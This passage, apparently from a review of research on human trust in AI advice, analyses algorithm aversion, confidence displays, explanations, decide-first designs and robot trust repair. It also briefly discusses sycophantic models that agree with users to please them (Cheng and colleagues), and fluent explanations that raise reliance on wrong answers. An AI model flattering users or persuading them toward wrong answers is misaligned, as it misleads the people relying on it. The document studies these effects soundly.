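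The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. The participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, most of the people who hadn't seen the model perform also chose it. People may therefore start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it once they see it err, as Dzindolet's students did with the aid that searched for camouflaged soldiers.

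People's preference for an algorithm also depends on which human it is compared with. Logg and colleagues' human advisers were ordinary people, and the preference for the algorithm shrank when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a 2021 study in which people revised their decisions more after a recommendation from a human expert than after one from an AI, although the size of the difference depended on whether the decision was medical or financial.

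Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals. These experts gave little weight to the advice they received, whether it came from a person or an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's as a result. This looks like general overconfidence rather than a dislike of algorithms.

The type of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies of about 82,000 participants in total. They concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't require treating someone as an individual. Otherwise, people tend to prefer the human. Patients may thus accept a program that measures a tumour but object to one that chooses their treatment, even if both are accurate. The analysis pools preferences, so it doesn't show whether they were justified.

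The student thesis *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* reports an experiment in which people followed advice about risky choices equally often whether it came from ChatGPT or another participant, with or without a time limit. A single null result could be due to a small sample, but the source label evidently doesn't have a large effect everywhere.

### Whether people expect machines to be perfect

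One explanation for why errors reduce trust in algorithms more than trust in people is that people expect machines to work almost flawlessly, an expectation psychologists call the perfect automation schema. A machine's mistake contradicts this expectation, so people should lose more trust and forgive less than they would after a mistake by a colleague, whom they expect to slip occasionally.

Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann (2007) gave people written descriptions of human and automated advisers, each presented as either a novice or an expert. People expected the automated advisers to be more reliable. Other participants then screened luggage with help from one of these advisers, which was right either 90% or 70% of the time. At 70%, people relied less on the "expert" machine than on the "expert" human. But they accepted more advice from the "novice" machine than from the "novice" human,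 so they treated machines more harshly only when the machines were presented as experts.

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that people expect AI to outperform human experts and punish it more for failing. In a simulated medical X-ray task, they described the same adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice, and had it work perfectly, then make errors, then work perfectly again. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Trust fell after the errors and later recovered, and people forgave all three to about the same degree, so neither part of that idea held up here.

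The results may differ partly because the experiments were done years apart. In 2007 people knew automation mainly as equipment that did one narrow job, while by the 2020s many had seen an AI system confidently give an absurd answer. But nobody has shown that this changed their expectations, and the two experiments also used different tasks.

Trust can fall further after a machine's error than after a person's even without a bias against machines. In the running-count model from an earlier section, suppose a user expects a machine to be right 90% of the time (counts of 9 and 1) and a person 70% of the time (counts of 7 and 3). One failure with a weight of 1 lowers trust in the machine by 8 percentage points, to 82%, and trust in the person by 6, to 64%. The machine loses more only because it started higher, and the user still trusts it more. It would be better evidence of bias if people relied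 less on a machine than on a human with the same record, as Madhavan and Wiegmann found for their less reliable experts.

Some extra caution after a machine's error can also be sensible. A radiologist who missed a fracture at the end of a night shift may well spot it the next morning, but a program will usually misread the same image in the same way until someone changes it. A doctor therefore has reason to distrust the program for that kind of image, but not to give up on it, as many of Dietvorst's participants did with the forecasting model.

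### When more is at stake

Lyons and Stokes (2012) had 40 people choose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map showed where attacks had happened, while a human adviser recommended a different route from the one the map supported. The three scenarios ranged from low to high danger. In the most dangerous one, people followed the human less often, which implies that they relied more on the map, but they didn't report any change in how much they intended to rely on either.

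Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (*In Automation We Trust?*, 2016) repeated the convoy task with 126 students and measured trust, which Lyons and Stokes had not. They also questioned whether the human's recommendations in the earlier experiment were consistent across scenarios. The students saw a map with three possible routes and a 30-second video of an intelligence officer who recommended a different route from the map's.

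Pearson and colleagues measured perceived risk and workload but did not vary either experimentally. All the students did the same task, apart from the order in which they saw the sources, and afterwards rated how risky and how demanding it had felt. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (standardised coefficient .23), but perceived risk had no clear relationship with trust in the map. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (−.25).

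These are correlations, and the causation in the first could be reversed, since students who found the officer convincing may have become more worried about bombs as a result. The workload questionnaire was also unreliable in this setting, with an internal consistency of only .49, perhaps because it asked about physical effort in a task done with a mouse. Although every student chose a route, the researchers reported only trust ratings, so we don't know whose advice the students took.

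Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler (2024), in *Trusting under risk*, compared human and AI advice at different levels of risk. According to Fike and colleagues, trust in the AI fell relative to trust in the human when the risk was high, but people's reliance changed less than their stated trust.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment in which customers of a European savings bank invested their own money. They were more likely to follow investment advice if a human banker had the final say over the AI's recommendation than if it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. Involving the banker didn't make the advice worse. Customers advised by a banker and an AI together may trust the pair more or less than either member. For this reason, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses separate questions about trust in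 a human adviser, the AI that assists the adviser and the two as a team.

| Study | How risk differed | What the researchers measured | Result where risk was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons and Stokes | Three scenarios | Choice of route | Less reliance on the human |
| Pearson and colleagues | Each student's own rating | Trust questionnaires | More trust in the human, no clear difference for the map |
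| Fahnenstich and colleagues | Set by the experimenters | Stated trust and reliance | Less trust in the AI relative to the human, with a smaller change in reliance |
| *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* | Riskier investments | Customers' investment decisions | A stronger pull towards advice with a human involved |

Lyons and Stokes are the exception, possibly because of their map. It showed past attacks that people could inspect for themselves, whereas the officer could only tell them which way to go. People facing more danger may want evidence they can check, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Neither convoy study can separate this desire for evidence from a preference for machines, because the map and the officer differed in much more than whether they were labelled human or machine.

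*The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* reports that people rejected an algorithm more often when its errors would have serious consequences, even though the algorithm was more likely to be right than the human expert. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of public attitudes, found that people accepted AI more in radiology and dermatology than in surgery, where errors feel more severe.

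This is an odd response if the goal is to match trust to reliability. Higher stakes are a reason to demand stronger evidence from people and machines alike before acting, as the thresholds in an earlier section show, but they don't make the less accurate source more accurate. Preferring the human makes more sense if the human can answer questions, notice what is unusual about a case or take responsibility for the result, but a simple label experiment includes none of these.

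### Several advisers at once

The emergency doctor had to weigh a colleague, an oximeter and a program together, but few experiments give people more than one adviser. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) gave teams two AI advisers in 24 competitive quiz games. The 23 players had experience of such competitions and played in teams of up to three, with each team picking its two AI systems from a pool of 16. On some questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

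Teams were right 43% of the time on their first answer and 82% after seeing the AIs' answers. An AI chosen at random was right 59% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 78% of the time, so the teams weren't simply copying.

Teams were much more likely to reject correct help from one AI when the other had given the same wrong answer as their own first answer, doing so 64.5% of the time. The overall rejection rate for correct help was 3.9%, though Gor and colleagues may have calculated it on a different base, since they also report that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct first answer in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall.

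Gor and colleagues call the first pattern confirmation bias, but much of it could be good judgement that happened to fail. Suppose the team is right 43% of the time and each AI 59%, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers match one time in five. When the team and one AI agree against the other AI, their shared answer will be right almost four times as often as the other AI's answer. Keeping a confirmed answer would then be the best policy, and the 64.5% comes only from cases where it failed. The shared answer's advantage shrinks if a question misleads people and AIs in the same way, and these questions were written to be difficult for both.

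Agreement between the two AIs may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because many of the systems used the same few language models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their agreement may have had a shared origin. Confidence scores didn't help settle disagreements. When teams chose an answer because of the scores, they were right 52.3% of the time. A score of 90% from one system may mean something quite different from the same score from another, and the players had no way to convert between them.

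The tournament was observational, so harder questions may account for some of these patterns. But the players cared about winning, and when the AIs disagreed, how often they picked the right AI answer rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

When the quiz teams had no answer, or had one they had little confidence in, they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was right in 73% of those cases, so adopting its answer was mostly a good decision. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what happens when the AI is nearly always wrong.

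In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The questions were chosen because one language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered them falsely. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined 1% of the questions when nothing was at stake, compared with 35% without AI.

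Across the conditions where people were not paid for accuracy, those with AI were right 9% of the time and those without it 27.5%. Some people with AI must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

Without payment, people lose nothing by answering wrongly, so they have little reason to say "I don't know" once a possible answer is on the screen. Three of the experiments therefore also tested groups who gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the two experiments where asking the AI was optional, payment made people ask it less often. Payment also raised accuracy among people with access to the AI, but they still rarely declined to answer. In the experiment with confidence ratings, the paid group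 with AI declined 2% of the questions, and the paid group without it declined 21%. Based on the published averages, people with AI would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, and people without it about 8 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough. Their own figures fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that people's mistake was to believe the AI. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. The paid group with AI rated their confidence at 74 on average, so if we read the ratings as percentages, they were right to answer given what they believed. By the same standard, the people without AI answered too readily, since their average confidence on the questions they answered can't have been above 48.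 However, people gave these ratings after answering, and committing to an answer may itself make people more confident.

Participants also had some reason to believe the AI. Several better-known models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, and participants received no feedback that could have warned them about this one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when the AI is usually right.

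Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, told IBM Think that people generally move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, while his participants seemed to outsource their judgement altogether. The paper likewise contrasts its results with older research in which people moved about a third of the way towards someone else's advice.

None of the experiments included a human adviser, so they can't support that contrast. The older figure comes largely from numerical estimates, where people start with their own guess and can move part of the way toward the advice. A shift of a third can't be measured when someone starts with "I don't know" and the advice is "green". People also tend to rely more on advice when a question is hard, and these questions were chosen for their difficulty.

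Evidence from other studies is mixed. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm than to other people, but even then they moved less than halfway toward its advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), a summary of a different study from Capraro's university, reports that people make less use of good advice than they could. A direct test would show two groups the same false film answers and tell one group that the answers came from a person who had seen the films. Howard and colleagues ran that kind of comparison with faces, and their volunteers followed the computer no more than they followed the human.

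## Experiments on helping people match trust to reliability

A hospital that has bought an X-ray program can rarely make it more accurate, but it can change what doctors see beside each result and when they see it. Researchers have tested several such changes, as well as training users beforehand. In most of the experiments, volunteers did tasks with known answers, such as guessing incomes or solving puzzles.

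A display improves calibration case by case only if it helps people tell a program's right answers from its wrong ones. If it only makes them follow the program more often, they will be more accurate when the program is better than they are, but they will also accept more of its mistakes.

### Stating overall accuracy

The simplest method is to tell users how often the program is right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other displays. Its 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and type of work. One group worked without AI help. The other four saw an AI's prediction, which was right for 32 of the 40, and each group was given different information about its reliability. Everyone practised on ten cases first and found out after every judgement whether they had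 been right.

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did reliably better than the group without AI. Compared with seeing only the AI's predictions, also knowing its overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed it by about a third, whether it was right or wrong. One would expect this, since the accuracy figure is the same for every case. Participants also couldn't use the figure to decide whether to believe themselves or the AI when they disagreed, because they were nearly as accurate as it was.

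Telling people an AI's overall accuracy is more useful when the AI is much more accurate than they are. In a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people trying to detect deception were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Telling people the AI's accuracy made them accept its advice more often, including its wrong advice, but their own accuracy still rose.

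### Showing confidence in each answer

A confidence figure varies from case to case, so it can help people tell more reliable answers from less reliable ones, which an overall figure can't do. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an influential early test in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They had 72 people predict incomes, then choose between their own answer and the AI's. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who could see it chose the AI's answer more often than people who couldn't. People who couldn't see it chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Showing the AI's confidence therefore made people's trust follow it more closely, but didn't make their final answers more accurate.

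Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. This matters because a doctor's best strategy depends on how well they read the images the program often gets wrong. Suppose, as in the first section, that a program reads 95% of sharp X-rays and 55% of blurred ones correctly, and half the images are blurred. A doctor who reads 85% of sharp images and 70% of blurred ones correctly should follow the program on sharp images and their own judgement on blurred ones. The doctor would then be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% alone and 75% for the program. But a doctor who reads only 50% of blurred images correctly should follow the program on those too. A confidence display can't improve on following the program every time, however well the doctor understands it.

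Behzad and colleagues' later experiment shows that a confidence display can raise accuracy. Their participants were almost as accurate as the AI on average, so their own judgement was worth keeping in more cases. Most of the benefit came from accepting good advice, because seeing the AI's confidence roughly doubled the odds that people followed its correct predictions but hardly changed how often they followed its wrong ones.

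### When the stated confidence is wrong

The small change for wrong predictions combines two large changes in opposite directions. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors so that four were made with low confidence and four with high confidence. The display cut the odds of people following a low-confidence error by 39% but nearly tripled the odds of their following a high-confidence one. People using a system that makes more of its mistakes with high confidence could therefore do worse with the display than without it.

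Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, examined such mistakes more directly. In their experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label fitted the outcome for eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and was reversed for seven. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted and by 2 points when it didn't. Misleading labels led people to give up right answers for wrong ones labelled high confidence, and to reject right answers labelled low confidence.

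Fregosi and colleagues call the first set of answers "calibrated", but a calibrated program is still wrong on 10% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and each of those mistakes would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. The 20 points therefore overstate how much a hospital could gain by correcting a program's confidence figures.

People can reason logically from a wrong confidence figure and still decide badly. A doctor who is right 70% of the time will sensibly follow a program's answer marked 90% confident, but if such answers are right only 60% of the time, following them lowers the doctor's accuracy on those cases by 10 percentage points. Participants in Li and Steyvers's study learned to correct for inflated confidence, but they had immediate feedback. Where doctors don't get that feedback, the hospital can compare the program's stated confidence with its accuracy on past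 patients and display the corrected figure.

The correction has to be based on data from similar patients, because a program's confidence can become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a program learned from an outbreak in which half the patients had dengue fever, and it gives a new patient an 80% chance of dengue. If only 2% of patients in the new clinic have dengue, the patient's chance is less than 8% by Bayes' rule, even if the symptoms are just as informative as before.

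von Felten and colleagues tested a similar situation with 46 people, who decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. They used one program trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed program made it harder for participants to rely on advice appropriately, while their reliance improved over time with the balanced one.

### Explaining the answer

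An explanation should help people catch a wrong answer if it reveals faulty reasoning, but it can also make the wrong answer more convincing. In an early study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong in two of their tasks. They also tried an adaptive display, which explained only the preferred answer when the AI was confident and the two leading answers when it wasn't. This seemed to help with some errors but didn't significantly improve overall performance.

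In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with other displays on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 students worked on visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid with one picture missing. In another, 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Twenty students used each display. Each student worked on ten problems, and the AI was right on six of them. In the table, "recovery" means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one.

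| Task and display | Followed right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
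| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from more than twice as many of the AI's errors as students who read a fluent explanation. But they also followed fewer of its right answers, so on average they solved only about a third of a puzzle more out of ten. Neither group clearly beat the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

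The first version of the paper reported a statistically significant difference in recovery between the displays, but it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. In a revision later that year, Cohen and colleagues reported that the difference was not significant (p = .055). If the displays had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 18 such experiments. Each percentage also comes from only 20 people who saw four wrong answers each, so a few unusually careful or trusting students could change it a lot. The results are consistent with showing probabilities having a large benefit or none.

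On the LSAT the pattern reversed. Explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the AI's answer alone, while probabilities didn't help, probably because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues again reported the same test statistic for both recovery and accuracy, so the evidence that explanations improved recovery is weaker than it looks.

One likely reason for the reversal is that a reader can compare an explanation of an LSAT question with the question itself. If the explanation attributes an assumption to an argument, the reader can check whether the argument relies on it. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader has to translate it back into shapes and positions. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments also differed in the quality of the explanations and probabilities, so they can't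 isolate the reason. Explanations don't always help with written tasks either. Bansal and colleagues found that they made errors worse on two tasks, one of which was the LSAT.

A heat map on an X-ray shows a doctor which pixels influenced the program, but not whether the program interpreted them correctly. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) criticises such methods because doctors can't use them to verify the answer. If the program diagnoses a collapsed lung, a more useful explanation would point out the edge of the lung and the absence of lung markings beyond it, since the doctor can look for both signs. But drawing attention to one finding may distract the doctor from another, a problem researchers have studied in professionals.

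Users' opinions are a poor guide to which explanations help. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), people who saw no explanation did better than people who saw several common kinds of explanation, including ones written by ChatGPT. Those who were more satisfied with the explanations, or trusted the AI more, tended to perform worse. A hospital that chooses a display by asking staff which they prefer could choose the one that misleads them most.

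### Deciding first, or waiting

If people accept advice without much thought, a designer can make them think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to ask for it. The study compared these three designs with displays that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

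The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of cases. In those cases, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time when it appeared immediately, and 48% of the time when they had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Even the second group picked the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with the other designs. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The interventions made people rely less on the AI, so they rejected more bad advice but also some good advice. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A 30-second wait before each of 40 X-rays would take 20 minutes of a radiologist's shift.

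Researchers now often measure reliance by having people answer before they see any advice, including in the logic puzzles described above, and people still over-rely on the advice. Answering first doesn't give them a reason to reject a particular piece of bad advice. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment on skin cancer in which people's first answers were right 53% of the time and their final answers 67%, still below the AI's accuracy. Their average accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong.

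People's confidence in their first answer also affects whether they change it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. When they disagreed with it, they switched 82% of the time if their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time if it was highest. The dairy operators showed a similar balance between trust and self-confidence. Relying on confidence in this way improves decisions only if confident people are more often right.

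Deciding first also makes agreement more informative, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure. A doctor who reads an X-ray before seeing the program's result forms a separate opinion, so agreement between the two is evidence that the reading is right. If the doctor sees the result first, they may agree partly because they copied it, much as the second sepsis alert only relayed the first. A hospital could also record the doctor's first opinion and send disagreements to another doctor.

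### Showing the record on similar cases

A program's past results can show where it tends to fail. Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to predict when the AI would be wrong, and used it for the last group in their experiment. The model sorted people with similar characteristics into categories, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant category, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. Unlike a confidence score, the category accuracy comes from counting right and wrong answers.

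Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, apply what is evidently the same experiment to medicine. They conclude that stating overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, while information about similar past cases did. Both conclusions come from comparisons with people who had no AI. The two groups that received information differed from each other by 1.9 percentage points, or about one standard error, so the experiment doesn't establish that information about similar cases helps more than overall accuracy.

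Gurney and colleagues also describe the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the 2025 results fit this poorly. Seeing that record raised the odds that people followed a confident error by 88%, compared with seeing only the prediction. The increase was smaller than with the confidence display, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The design partly explains this result, because the researchers chose cases where the record and the AI's confidence would point in the same direction.

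*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) supports the idea more broadly. In experiments with 225 people on three kinds of task, participants read descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions helped them correct the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. A doctor using an X-ray program, for example, might read that it often misses small lung collapses on images taken at the bedside. This would raise the functional specificity of the doctor's trust, and the doctor could remember it without another number on the screen.

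The main difficulty is compiling the record. Somebody has to establish the right answer for many past patients, decide which patients count as similar, and repeat the work when the program changes. Narrow groups also contain few cases. If a program was right for 17 of 20 similar patients, its observed accuracy is 85%, but its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. A display that gives only the 85% still implies more precision than the data support.

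### Disclosing limits and practising with errors

A hospital could also explain a program's weaknesses before anyone uses it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports a test in which 418 people in the UK assessed 15 predictions by a program that looks for skin cancer. One group received only a basic introduction, while three others also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

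Disclosing this limit changed people's ratings of individual predictions somewhat, compared with the basic introduction, but the effect depended on which measure of the program's performance the researchers used. It didn't reliably change answers to a general trust questionnaire once they allowed for people's existing attitudes. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions didn't matter either. The study measured ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have made a better decision.

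The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's case ratings matched the program's performance, while the set of 15 cases they happened to see explained about 31%. The researchers conclude that experience mattered more than information. But part of this result comes from how the match is calculated, because the program's accuracy differed between sets. If everyone rates the program at 70%, people who saw a set where it was right 70% of the time will look perfectly calibrated, and people who saw a set where it was right 50% of the time will be 20 points off, even though nobody has learned anything. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

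The study also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. To learn from practice when a program fails, people need to see its mistakes and know that they are mistakes.

If a program is right 99% of the time, about 60% of trainees will finish 50 ordinary practice cases without seeing an error, so a trainer has to add some deliberately. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested the effect of exposing trainees to errors with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant using an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly.

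Adding errors to training can also make people overestimate how often the program fails. If a trainer puts five errors into 50 cases, trainees may conclude that the program is wrong 10% of the time when the true figure is 1%. Trainers should therefore also tell them the real error rate and use practice errors that resemble the program's actual failures, so that people learn where to check rather than to distrust everything. Even then, training doesn't always improve results. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people learned rules about when to rely on an AI. On multiple-choice questions where the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people, those who used it were right about 75% of the time with or without the training.

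### How a language model words its answer

A language model's wording can affect users' trust without any separate display. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

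Expressions of doubt help users only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and expresses doubt in 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Its doubtful answers would be right 57% of the time and its other answers 89% of the time, so users would have good reason to check the doubtful ones first. If the model added the same warning to every answer, the warning wouldn't help users tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

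In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with people's confidence in that answer after reading the model's explanation. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and were worse than the model's own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to match the internal probabilities narrowed both gaps. This approach depends on those probabilities being informative, and the models' confident errors on the LSAT show that they sometimes aren't.

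In the same experiments, longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Fluent argument can have a similar effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations that varied in how persuasive they were. The explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and accuracy didn't improve. A model can write a long, fluent case for almost any answer, so length and fluency are weak evidence that the answer is right.

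A model's agreement with the user is another poor signal of reliability. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a model more, and were more willing to use it again, when it endorsed their side of a personal conflict. But agreement is weaker evidence when a model tends to please its users. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis. If a model agrees with 90% of correct diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones, its agreement should raise the doctor's confidence to 95%. If it tends to please and agrees with 95% of correct diagnoses and 60% of wrong ones, the doctor's confidence should rise only to 79%. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a model like this should decide first, then ask for a diagnosis without mentioning their own.

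## Experiments on repairing trust after an error

When a program misreads an X-ray, the hospital can correct the fault, say something to the doctors who use the program, or do both. Most experiments on trust repair test what to say. In 2025, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared robots that tried to restore trust with robots that didn't. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood considers it too small to matter in practice, according to Hindi (2025), *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*.

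A "small" effect is conventionally a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the pooled effect was around that size, there would be about a 56% chance that a person who heard an apology would report more trust than a person who heard nothing, compared with 50% if apologies had no effect.

### The usual experiment

Participants work with a robot that performs well, then rate their trust. The robot makes a mistake and they rate it again. It then attempts a repair, and they give a third rating. Suppose a hospital robot takes medicine to the wrong room. It could respond in several ways:

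- Apology: "I'm sorry I went to the wrong room."
- Denial: "I went to the room on the list. The list was wrong."
- Explanation: "Dirt on my camera made me misread the room number."
- Promise: "I'll get the next delivery right."
- Compensation: the robot makes up for the loss, for example by doing an extra delivery.

The first four come from research on trust between people. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert) found that the evidence on whether they work for robots is fragmented.

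These experiments need a control group that gets no repair attempt, because trust can recover on its own. Suppose average trust is 8 out of 10 before the mistake, 4 after it and 7 after an apology. If trust also climbs back to 6 among people who heard nothing, the apology accounts for only one of the three points regained.

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports on 14 people who worked with a small humanoid robot, after ten others were excluded because of technical faults. Trust fell after the violation and rose after the repair attempt, and the researchers concluded that the repair had worked. But all 14 people received it, so the rise could have come from time passing or from further contact with the robot.

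*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when called. Half the participants saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first, which was true in both versions. The robot came back after 30 seconds and worked normally.

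| Average trust (1 to 10) | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but by the end trust had recovered almost completely. In the comparison group, which received no explanation, trust still regained about half of what it had lost. Without that group, all of the recovery would have seemed to come from the explanation.

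The benefit is less clear on the 20-item questionnaire that participants completed before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues treat this as support for explaining, because only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

Trust is usually harder to repair when people blame a failure on a lack of integrity than when they blame it on a lack of skill. In earlier experiments with robots, apologies worked better after failures of skill, and denials worked better after failures of integrity.

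People have good reason to react this way. Suppose a good radiologist misreads 5% of difficult images and a poor one misreads 20%. A single misreading then multiplies the odds that the radiologist is poor by four. But if an honest radiologist falsifies one record in 1,000 and a dishonest one falsifies one in ten, a single falsified record multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 100. Admitting a misreading therefore does little damage to trust, while admitting to a falsified record gives people strong evidence that the radiologist is dishonest.

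Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared errors with deliberate choices in a simulated military mission. A human or robot partner led the way and warned of danger, but the pair then ran into a hazard. The partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting a failure to detect the threat restored ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting a deliberate choice restored only ratings of ability.

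Participants had reason to trust the partner less after its choice, because the choice helped them predict what it would do next time. Someone who cares more about safety than speed should expect to disagree with it again. The recovery of trust after an error is harder to justify, because a partner that admits to missing one threat has given no reason to think it will spot the next.

The evidence on denials is especially inconsistent. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes studies in which apologies that accepted the blame repaired trust better than denials, and in some conditions denying was worse than saying nothing. Yet denials sometimes protect trust well, probably because people can't always tell whether they are true. If a robot blames an error on its room list, a person who knows the list was correct will see the denial as a second failure.

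### Repeated failures, broken promises and timing

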